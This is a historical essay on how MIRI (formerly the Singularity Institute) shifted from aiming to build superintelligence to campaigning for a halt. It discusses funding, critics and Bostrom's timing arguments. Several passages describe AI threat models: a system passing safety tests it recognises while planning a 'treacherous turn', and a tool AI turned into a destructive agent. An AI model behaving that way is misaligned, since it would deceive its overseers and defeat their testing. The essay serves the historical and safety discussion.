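None of the four versions contains the word "Singularity", which the Institute used freely elsewhere. In April 2001, Yudkowsky invited donations in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* and gave the long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building a seed AI. The tax return for the same year gave the purpose as creating a Friendly AI. Both phrases describe the same project, so even at the start the Institute used the word for some audiences and not for others.

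The institute added the words "safe" and "stable" to its stated purpose in 2007, at least four years after Yudkowsky had concluded that an unsafe AI would kill everyone. The earlier word "Friendly" had already expressed the same idea. The new element was "Artificial General Intelligence", the name of Ben Goertzel's field, and Timelines dates his appointment as director of research to that year. He stepped down in 2010, when the institute changed its purpose from developing an AGI to developing the theory of a safe one. Changes of staff explain these two revisions at least as well as changes of belief do.

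The 2010 mission statement is the only one that mentions human survival. MIRI removed the mention in 2013, although its staff had not become more hopeful. MIRI now warns on its website that the default outcome is extinction, but its *Transparency and Financials* page gives its goal as ensuring "a positive impact". The wording of a mission statement is therefore a poor measure of the staff's alarm, but better evidence of what they meant to do. The Institute's whole purpose in 2000 was to build an AI, but by 2013 MIRI would build one only if necessary. That change followed from Yudkowsky's discovery that he did not know how to build a safe AI.

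### Danger first in 2010, benefit first in 2011

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote for academic readers, begins with the danger. Its stated interest is in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". It restates the argument that a superintelligence might use up the scarce resources people need to live, and describes what Bostrom later called the treacherous turn. It adds that an intelligence explosion might be too fast for researchers and policymakers to develop safeguards while it is happening.

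The benefits appear about halfway through, in an answer to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had suggested restricting such technologies worldwide. Yudkowsky and colleagues replied that a well-designed AI could help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war. They argued that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce, because people would want these benefits and AI would give its owners a competitive advantage. The Institute's 2002 web page had instead presented the benefits as a reason to hurry.

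The paper also sets narrower goals than *Creating Friendly AI*. Nobody can tell by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. Similarly, researchers might be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do, though not the result. They would still have to choose the right goal. An AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery, so the paper calls for a machine that could work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. It lists this as a research problem, alongside emulating human brains and preventing an arms race in which the least careful competitor wins.

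A year later the Singularity Institute reversed the order in its *Strategic Plan*, putting the benefits before the dangers. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, wrote in the opening letter that superintelligent agents with "stable, beneficial goals" could bring "unprecedented well-being to Earth and beyond". He did not say what would happen if they had other goals, and he did not use the word "risk". The plan then states the institute's mission, "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". It discusses danger after that, first through a comparison with the extra safety measures that engineers build into bridges, and then by claiming that no other organisation was dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

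The two documents addressed different readers, and nothing suggests that the staff had become more optimistic between them. The plan reads as a prospectus for donors and partners. It mentions press coverage, promises better financial controls, and explains what the Institute would do with another $500,000 a year, such as hiring two researchers and running a summer programme for young mathematicians. The two texts are also consistent, since the paper mostly describes the default outcome and Vassar described the conditional one. But someone who read only Vassar's letter would not have learned that his colleagues were worried about extinction.

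The Institute still used the word "singularity" when it set its first priority for 2011 and 2012, which was research on "creating a positive singularity".

### Seven years of Summits

Most people who heard of the Institute in these years probably did so through its annual Singularity Summits, which ran from 2006 to 2012. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that about 600 people came to the second one, in San Francisco. They considered whether a superintelligence would keep humans as pets, and whether it would turn the whole Earth, people included, into "computronium", meaning matter arranged for computing.

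So the Summits did cover the danger. At the same meeting Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, spoke on "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence", and Yudkowsky and colleagues later cited that talk for their argument about scarce resources. Hanson and Goertzel spoke at other Summits. But Kurzweil spoke at all seven, and he was far more famous than anyone on the staff. Yudkowsky had complained in 2002 that Kurzweil could not see the point of trying to influence the Singularity, yet the Institute now had him speak every year at an event named for a term that many people knew from his book.

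The Institute had practical reasons for running the Singularity Summit. Staff members told Karnofsky in February 2011 that it was slightly "revenue-positive", and in August the *Strategic Plan* described it as a growing source of funds. The Summit also brought in scientists who went on to do relevant work, including Omohundro and Chalmers. Jaan Tallinn, who also spoke with Karnofsky that year, valued it as a place to discuss and spread the Institute's ideas, though he thought that tools for making AI safer would be worth more than awareness.

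Some supporters disliked the word "Singularity" because they thought that people had come to associate it with utopian stories, and that this hid what the Institute was working on. One of them observed that dropping the word would mean changing the Institute's name. Yudkowsky seems to have felt much the same. In an introduction on his website, he wrote that the term had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and told readers to "forget the word". The page is hard to date, because it describes a book as due in late 2006 but uses the name MIRI.

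Money was one reason the Institute kept the word "Singularity" for longer than its writers would have liked. A summit on catastrophic AI risk would have suited the 2010 paper better, but it probably would not have sold a thousand tickets.

### What GiveWell wanted to know

From 2010 the Institute was also under pressure from GiveWell, whose readers kept asking whether they should donate to the Institute. In *Singularity Summit*, a June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

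In the comments, readers gave him an argument based on the size of the stakes. Nick Beckstead compared it to voting. In some American swing states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet few people think it foolish to vote. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 70 million of the people then alive. A donor with a 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that would save an expected seven lives.

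Karnofsky replied that small probabilities did not bother him if he trusted them, and that he would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. With the Institute, he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low. He compared donating to "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. Anyone can make such a promise, so a person who accepts the reasoning will give up the wallet every time.

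This exchange counts against the suspicion that the Institute took up the language of risk to attract money. Karnofsky told the staff in February 2011 that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including the view that unfriendly AI was an existential risk. He still would not recommend the Institute, so more alarming language would not have changed his mind. He lacked evidence that the staff were the right people to deal with the risk, and he asked for achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications or products. The staff said they were trying to publish in academic journals for this reason, and agreed that a tiny chance of success was not a good enough reason for anyone to support them.

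The Institute's staff would not promise Karnofsky products. They described their mission as making sure that somebody built Friendly AI before anybody built the unfriendly kind, and they feared that useful general techniques would help the wrong projects. Karnofsky suggested harmless areas such as speech recognition or translation, but they still disagreed. Their beliefs mattered more in this decision than audience or funding. In 2001 the Institute had launched a programming language for anyone to use, but ten years later its staff turned down an obvious way to earn money and respect because they were afraid of speeding up AI development.

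They also told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more money. Expenses were around $500,000 a year, and they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. A charity that depends this heavily on a few donors has good reason to care what they think. Tallinn had started giving by then, and had been frightened of AI before he gave. The *Strategic Plan*, published six months after the interview, lists reforms that an evaluator would welcome, such as independent board members and published accounts. The timing is consistent with GiveWell's influence but does not prove it.

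### Could the Institute make things worse?

Karnofsky published his full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He argued that if people accepted the Institute's arguments, the risk of a catastrophe would go up.

Karnofsky began by granting, for the sake of argument, that the Institute had built a superintelligence and that 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked its argument that the machine's goals were Friendly. If the Institute then switched the machine on, he put the chance of a result about as bad as unfriendly AI at more than 90%. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His main reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, on cryptography, where after decades of practice experts still publish proofs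 of security that turn out to contain a mistake or to define "security" wrongly.

Karnofsky thought the same technology could be used more safely as what he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and shows the user the best one, but does not drive the car. Both a tool and what he called an agent calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then displays the answer and the reasoning, while the agent carries out the action. He argued that a tool has no wishes, and so no wish to deceive its user. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, so he expected AGI to do the same, and he complained that the Institute took for granted in its papers that an AGI would be an agent.

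The charge that the Institute was raising the risk depends on how many builders it steered away from tool AIs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first superintelligence will be a tool, and that tools lead to disaster 30% of the time, ordinary agents 99% of the time, and agents built with the Institute's theory 90% of the time.

- Without the Institute, the risk is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 99%, or 64.5%.
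- If every builder of an agent uses the theory, but the Institute's papers cut the chance of a tool to 40%, the risk is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 90%, or 66%.
- If they cut it only to 45%, the risk is 63%.

With these invented numbers, the theory makes every agent safer, but the Institute can still do harm overall. Karnofsky needed to show that the Institute was influencing what people built. A year earlier, he had told the staff that the people best placed to judge their arguments mostly ignored them. If so, the Institute would be less useful but also less dangerous.

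Tallinn had already heard an early version of the idea from Karnofsky, and his answers in their correspondence are among the best. He pointed out that a few lines of code could turn a powerful predictor into an agent. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly asks the tool which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then sends that data. A bug or a badly worded request might be enough to cause this by accident. Karnofsky replied that nobody connects Google Maps to the steering wheel by accident. He worried more about a person using a tool to take over the world, and Tallinn agreed that Friendliness research would not help much against that.

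Others told Karnofsky that builders would choose agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security against such people. This is a fair objection to the Institute's programme, but in making it Karnofsky concedes that some people might not use the technology safely even if a safe way exists. Builders may also want agents for convenience, because a program that does the job saves its user the trouble of following instructions.

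The Institute took the critique well. Muehlhauser, its executive director since November 2011, had read a draft. He generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the discussion of tools in the second group. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the Institute was "undergoing comprehensive changes". Timelines quotes him as saying that he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate when he arrived as an intern in April 2011. Two former employees had stolen about $118,000 from the Institute. Yudkowsky called the critique the second attempt at informed criticism of the Institute, after Hanson's. He and Muehlhauser both published longer replies that summer.

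Karnofsky's critique came too late to explain why the Institute began speaking of risk. By then, the paper that put danger first was two years old, and the mission of ensuring that superhuman intelligence "benefits society" was nearly a year old. The critique may have hastened the move towards research and plainer argument, but the staff had already planned that in 2011.

### The sale and the new name

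On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a training organisation Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the Summit. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser called this part of the biggest shift in the Institute's operations since 2006. He declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", saying that the Institute had gathered enough supporters to find good researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them. Most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. As part of the deal, the Institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with Singularity University.

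ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of its tax returns, gives the finances on either side of the sale.

| Year | Donations | Income from programmes | Sales of assets | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $159,000 | – | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $282,000 | – | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $332,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $366,000 | $702,000 |

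The programme income ended when the Summit did, so most of it presumably came from the Summit. Asset sales over the two years totalled about $698,000, almost exactly what MIRI spent in 2013. This summary of the returns does not identify the assets, but the timing suggests that the Summit accounted for much of the money. If so, the Institute sold one of its most valuable assets, the word "Singularity", to pay for research.

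It is unlikely that donors forced the change. Donations had risen by half in 2012, under the old name.

MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January, saying it needed one because of its agreement with Singularity University. It chose the name after market research. Researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and warned that its activities might change. MIRI wrote that university departments had learned long ago to choose bland names, and listed several examples, including the Santa Fe Institute. "MIRI" was also easy to spell. In MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser repeated that it was "a feature, not a bug" for the name to reveal so little.

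The organisation dropped its old name because of the contract and chose the new one to help recruit researchers. Neither reason involves a change of mind about what superintelligence would do, and the new name mentions neither risk nor the Singularity. Judging by a comment in the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, supporters were mostly relieved. The commenter thought that "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers strange first impressions.

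MIRI stated in the announcement that its mission "remains the same". That was true of the mission it had adopted by 2011, but not of its mission in 2000. The Institute had similarly claimed in its December 2012 newsletter to have argued "since our founding in 2000" that self-improving AI was an existential risk, and to have spent twelve years largely on building a movement. The first claim fits Yudkowsky's writings from January 2001 onwards better than those from before the founding, and the second leaves out the years he spent trying to design an AI.

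Anissimov, who had handled MIRI's public relations, left in January 2013, partly because of the sale and partly because of a new communications strategy. In April Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. From then on it wrote mainly for people who might do the research or fund it.

### "Robust and beneficial"

The Summit also influenced the language through the physicist Max Tegmark, who spoke there in 2011. Timelines quotes a claim that the conference played "a key causal role" in interesting him in the subject. In 2014 he and Tallinn, with others, founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. On 2–5 January 2015 the institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who had worried about superintelligence for years, among them Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser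 and Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares later called the meeting the turning point at which leading academics began to take AI risk seriously.

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter the same month calling for research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that they must do what people want them to do. The letter mentions the possible end of disease and poverty before "pitfalls", and does not mention extinction or the Singularity.

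The letter's wording allowed people who disagreed about the danger to sign it. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone can support a call for robust and beneficial systems, and so can someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand and mainly wants self-driving cars to stop reliably. In 2009 the AAAI panel had dismissed the radical outcomes but asked for more work on verifying how complex systems behave. People with that outlook could support the letter without changing their minds about an intelligence explosion. The wording was hardly a sign that the people behind the letter had become less worried, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which MIRI had helped with, had appeared only six months earlier.

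The drawback was that a signature on such a letter reveals almost nothing about what the signer expects to happen. The long list of names was evidence that the research had become respectable, but not that AI researchers had come to share MIRI's forecast.

MIRI also took up the phrase, and in 2016 it held a Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI. That August it received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of Karnofsky's work at GiveWell. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was making the grant "despite our strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed.

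## Did the hope change, or only the odds?

MIRI later had strong doubts about its own research too. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI quoted him in a January 2024 strategy statement. By then its first priority was campaigning for an international halt to AI development.

An organisation founded to build a superintelligence now wants to stop anyone from building one. Its staff may no longer want a future with superintelligence, or they may want it as much as ever but no longer expect to survive its arrival.

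### "Death with dignity"

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that survival was unattainable, so people should at least make a better effort before they died. The title was a joke, but he and Soares later endorsed a clarification that nearly everything else in the post was serious.

Eliezer Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so a project earns one point each time it doubles those odds. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one point, as does raising it from 33% to 50%. The points are a poor way to compare these two projects, because the second saves more than 160 times as many lives on average. They were useful to people who saw no realistic chance of survival and would otherwise have considered everything they did worthless.

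The LessWrong post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted, for the sake of argument, that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. It objected only to the phrase "die with dignity", which its author found depressing and doubted would help. In card games, playing to your outs means playing as if the cards that can still save you will come. Yudkowsky had warned against doing this carelessly. He argued that people who make one convenient assumption, because all is lost otherwise, tend to make more, and after three assumptions with a 20% chance each, they are planning for a world with a probability below 1%. He had once reasoned in a similar way, ignoring the possibility that life was meaningless because no plan could matter if it was.

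Yudkowsky also recalled that he had worked hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, whereas he was now writing about doubling it "from 0% to 0%". The 50% figure is an undated recollection, but the fall is too large for faulty memory to explain. He added that he regretted the planet's death and would not pretend otherwise.

In 2023 an interviewer asked Yudkowsky about a MIRI executive's remark that "We've given up hope, but not the fight". According to the *Transcript*, he replied that people without good ideas can only pursue their mediocre ones "until the world ends". By January 2024, MIRI saw "a glimmer of hope" in politics. ChatGPT had made the public and policymakers more willing to discuss extinction than the staff had expected. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the participants, including MIRI's chief executive, for their probability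 of doom.

MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If they would not, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. It thought these efforts were "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan was worse. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better suited to research than to campaigning, and would achieve more in the next few years by persuading AI companies and scientific advisers.

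MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the staff as more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about a halt lasting "a very long time". That December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research. MIRI did not give a probability that governments would do so.

In 2000 Yudkowsky thought that humanity's best chance of survival was to build superintelligence. By 2025 he and Soares expected that building it would kill everyone by default, and they titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a LessWrong *Book Review*, the reviewer added a condition that the title omits, that superintelligence is built "under anything like present conditions" with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer agreed with the claim after adding "probably" before "dies".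 On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the situation "not hopeless" because people can still prevent superintelligence from being built.

MIRI has kept to this position since the book. In his *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls asking why he should fund MIRI rather than better-connected groups and being told "moral clarity". In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, which continued into January 2026, a commenter who evidently spoke for MIRI said it intended to try things unlike anything it had done before, with the book as the nearest precedent.

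### What reversed

MIRI's history page gives its goal in 2000 as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI", and its 2024 strategy statement adds that the founders assumed that "greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality". This account is franker than the December 2012 newsletter, in which the Institute claimed to have been warning of existential risk since its founding. But it leaves out Yudkowsky's fear of a nanotechnological war and his admission in 1998 that even ethical superintelligences might take people apart, which makes the founders seem more trusting than they were.

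Yudkowsky also used to trust a small team of gifted engineers more than any government, and he thought a worldwide ban was impossible. MIRI now places most of its remaining hope in an international ban. According to the strategy statement, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity should not attempt alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability", which also rules out an attempt by their own team.

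They would like to make people more intelligent first. In the supplement to their book, the page *Why would making humans smarter help?* says that the alignment problem does not look fundamentally unsolvable, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a solution from something that merely looks like one. They suggest using biotechnology to produce researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, who would then have years or decades to work on the problem. They call this one option among several, and insist that AI development has to stop before any of them can succeed.

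In 1999 Yudkowsky told den Otter that human-based Powers would almost certainly be hostile if AI-based ones were. In the supplement, he and Soares argue that people come "pre-aligned", with emotions and social motives that a machine lacks. Both claims can be true, because a researcher slightly cleverer than Einstein would be far less capable than a Power. But Yudkowsky, who once rejected waiting for better human minds because it would take too long, now wants the world to wait for them.

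### What they still want

MIRI's staff still expect machines to surpass people. In autumn 2023 most of its researchers answered a poll about when AGI would arrive, and the median answer was nine years. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52.

MIRI still thinks the good outcome would be wonderful. In its strategy statement, the organisation says that a safe transition would bring "unprecedented levels of prosperity" and that never developing superintelligence would be "an enormous tragedy". Vassar had promised "unprecedented well-being" in 2011. The outcome MIRI expects from a safe transition has hardly changed, but its estimate of the chance of achieving one has fallen sharply.

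The hope did change, but earlier. In the 1990s Yudkowsky wanted whatever a superintelligence would discover to be right, even if it was bad for people. In *Losing the Future*, another page of the supplement, he and Soares want galaxies "full of entities who care about one another, having fun". They give a superintelligence "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" of caring about consciousness, and a still lower chance of caring about happy experiences. They reason that a chess computer plays well without feeling anything, and that a machine that is not conscious has no reason to make itself conscious.

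Even a machine that valued pleasure might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain able to feel it, which they would regard as a tragedy compared with a future of varied lives. Yudkowsky could not have objected to this in 1998, when he thought no human objection could count against a superintelligence's conclusions. He gave up that view between 2000 and 2003, about two decades before he came to see a good outcome as unlikely.

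### Bostrom and the case for a short wait

In 2014, Bostrom compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, he asks what could give life meaning if humanity avoids disaster and machines can do everything. The Decoder's *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways* reports his worry that superintelligence would undermine much of what people now live for, but describes him as still optimistic.

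Two years later Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ageing. He supposed that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them an average of about 1,400 years left. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

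Waiting may still be better than launching at once, because safety research can lower the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after success, 1/1,400. If research lowers the risk at a continuous yearly rate r, Bostrom's solution amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

These examples apply his formula without any of his later refinements:

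| Risk if launched today | Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| 95% | 10% | 15 years | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 36 years | 69% |
| 99% | None | Never launch | – |

The last row is close to how MIRI sees the present situation. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and that research is making no progress, can accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still refuse to launch. On these assumptions, Bostrom and MIRI disagree about the odds.

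The two papers may also differ in whose interests they count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist. *Astronomical Waste* had shown how much this matters, since anyone who counts future generations equally should accept far longer delays for the sake of safety. In a preface to the LessWrong version of the newer paper, Bostrom says he had planned to cover the view that includes future generations too, but left it out because of the paper's length. A reply to a reader's comment on the paper, evidently his, says he would not argue that the narrower view is correct. The paper is therefore weak evidence that he has changed his mind about what matters most.

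Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until AGI is possible and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers will have the real system to study. This resembles his 2003 advice, except that death from ageing has replaced nanotechnology as the main reason to hurry.

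The value of the late pause depends on what researchers can learn from a system that may be cleverer than they are. In one version of his model, a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails each safety test 80% of the time, so dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. But a machine planning Bostrom's "treacherous turn" will pass any test it recognises, and the pause will reassure people without making them safer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that researchers could not check its proposals.

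Bostrom's objections to a longer halt are harder for MIRI to dismiss. Development might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Computers would keep improving, so progress might be explosive once the halt ended. A strictly enforced worldwide ban might also become permanent. MIRI partly concedes this last point, since it expects regulators to have trouble judging when it is safe to resume. As a remedy, Soares suggests that researchers work instead on enhancing or emulating human minds, where success is easier to recognise.

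### Whose extinction?

Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Émile Torres, who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, treats this as a deception. In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres argues that the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, really means "if anyone builds ASI [artificial superintelligence] in the near future", and that Yudkowsky and Soares want it built as quickly as possible once it is controllable.

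Torres's main documentary evidence is an accurately quoted footnote to MIRI's communications strategy, in which MIRI (2024) wrote that failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday "would be tragic". But MIRI also wrote in that footnote that people should build them "only once we know how to do so safely", and it expects that to take a very long time. Yudkowsky's 1996 slogan, "as quickly as possible", is a poor description of his current policy.

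The charge of concealment is stronger. Torres says the book does not convey this hope to its readers. In its strategy, MIRI had planned a short book for general audiences, along with an online reference for the "nuance and complexity" that the book would have to omit. Yudkowsky had recommended much the same arrangement in 2000. MIRI also says in the strategy that it is "simply telling the truth as we know it", and criticises other organisations for watering down their message in public.

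MIRI announced this plan openly, though, and the hope appears on the book's website. The plan half meets Yudkowsky's old rule for publicity. The argument still holds when readers learn the rest, because someone who hears that the authors want superintelligence in a century has just as much reason to oppose building it now. But their feelings may change, and a reader who joined the cause to keep humanity as it is could reasonably feel misled.

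Torres also argues that Yudkowsky and Soares use "extinction" in a special sense. Terminal extinction means that our species dies out, whether or not it leaves successors, while final extinction means that it dies out without leaving any posthuman descendants.

| What happens | Are living people killed? | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence kills everyone and leaves no descendants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
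| Posthuman descendants kill everyone who is unmodified | Yes | Yes | No |
| People alter themselves and their children until no *Homo sapiens* remain | No | Yes | No |
| Modified and unmodified people live side by side | No | No | No |

Torres believes that Yudkowsky and Soares object only to final extinction. *Losing the Future* partly supports this, since they say they don't much care whether our descendants have two eyes or five. They could therefore accept the third case, but that doesn't mean they would accept the second. Torres tends to conflate the two by describing the third as our species being "eliminated".

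The interviews Torres quotes are more damaging. Yudkowsky told the AI writer Daniel Faggella that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get godlike beings who care about each other and have fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off", though he added that people do not face this choice. In another conversation he imagined clearing humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park, and doubted whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children if transhuman ones were possible. But he also said in that conversation that he saw the case for letting living people keep their present minds and have eternal youth.

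If Truthdig quotes him fairly, he still holds part of his old ranking. In 1998 he would have sided with the superintelligences against humanity, whatever they turned out to value. Now he would do so only if they were loving and happy, and he thinks nobody knows how to make them that way. A reader can find that choice appalling and still agree with him about what a superintelligence built today would do.

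Some people do welcome replacement. The Mindplex reviewer, in a piece whose title assures Yudkowsky that everything will be fine, expects something smarter to replace humanity eventually and thinks of our successors as grandchildren. Even he opposes the sudden extinction of people like himself. He differs from Yudkowsky mainly in trusting these successors to turn out well.

Torres agrees that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably destroy everyone, but wants a permanent ban on the grounds that no control could last. A system that keeps rewriting itself would need a "perpetual safety device", a phrase Torres takes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If each redesign has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the machine's goals, the chance that they survive a thousand redesigns is 37%. But if the first redesign carries a 1% risk and each later one half the risk of the one before,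 the total risk never reaches 2%. Safety therefore has to improve faster than the risks accumulate. Nobody knows how to arrange that, but the argument does not prove it impossible.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism and several related movements, including Singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism. They and the science writer Adam Becker trace both the hope for paradise and the fear of extinction to transhumanism. This account of the origins is largely right for the organisations in this history, given the Extropians' mailing list and the Institute's transhumanist donors.

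R. U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, pressed Torres on how many people really accept the whole TESCREAL bundle. In the introduction to their interview, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius says that his reaction to those who take it too seriously has always been "are you for real?" Torres shows that a person can hold the fear without the hope. The fear is also older than the movement, since Turing and Good wrote about machines taking control long before the Extropians existed.

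Both hope and fear depend on the assumption that the outcome will be all or nothing and will depend on alignment alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this view as common but rejects it, arguing that people should also prepare for the many other upheavals an intelligence explosion would bring. If the paper is right, futurists who expect paradise and those who expect extinction may be making the same mistake.

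### Did the warnings help start the race?

Critics also accuse Yudkowsky of helping to create the industry he now wants to shut down. Transformer's *Book Review* argues that his warnings about AI's power were "intoxicating" as well as alarming, and mentions Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that Yudkowsky is "credited as an inspiration" in the field. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman had a reason to embarrass a critic, but he gave specifics, saying that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

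The first of these has good support. DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit. Thiel, already a major donor to the Institute, became one of their first large investors. Legg had debated Friendly AI with Yudkowsky in blog comments two years before the summit. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also alarmed Elon Musk, who praised it publicly in 2014 and helped to found OpenAI the following year.

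This is good evidence that the Institute and its allies influenced who entered the race and when, but much weaker evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. The Institute contributed nothing to the advances in neural networks that changed researchers' minds. Google was building large neural networks before it bought DeepMind in 2014. Most AI researchers ignored the Institute at the time, and by 2011 its staff were trying not to speed up the field.

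Suppose the publicity brought superintelligence forward by three years but started serious safety research ten years sooner. Researchers would then have seven more years to work on the problem. MIRI cannot easily call this a gain, as someone more optimistic about the research could, because it believes the field has made little progress on the central difficulties. On that view, the extra years of research achieved little, while three more years without superintelligence would be worth having. On its history page, MIRI regrets that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" but does not discuss whether they contributed to it.

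The same risk applies to MIRI's present campaign. Bostrom warns that calls for a pause could draw governments' attention to how much power AI might give them, and intensify the competition. MIRI's communications strategy relies on policymakers coming to believe that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". A government that believes this would see nothing to gain from winning the race, unless it thinks its own engineers would be more careful than anyone else's. But if it believes only that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, it has a reason to build it first.
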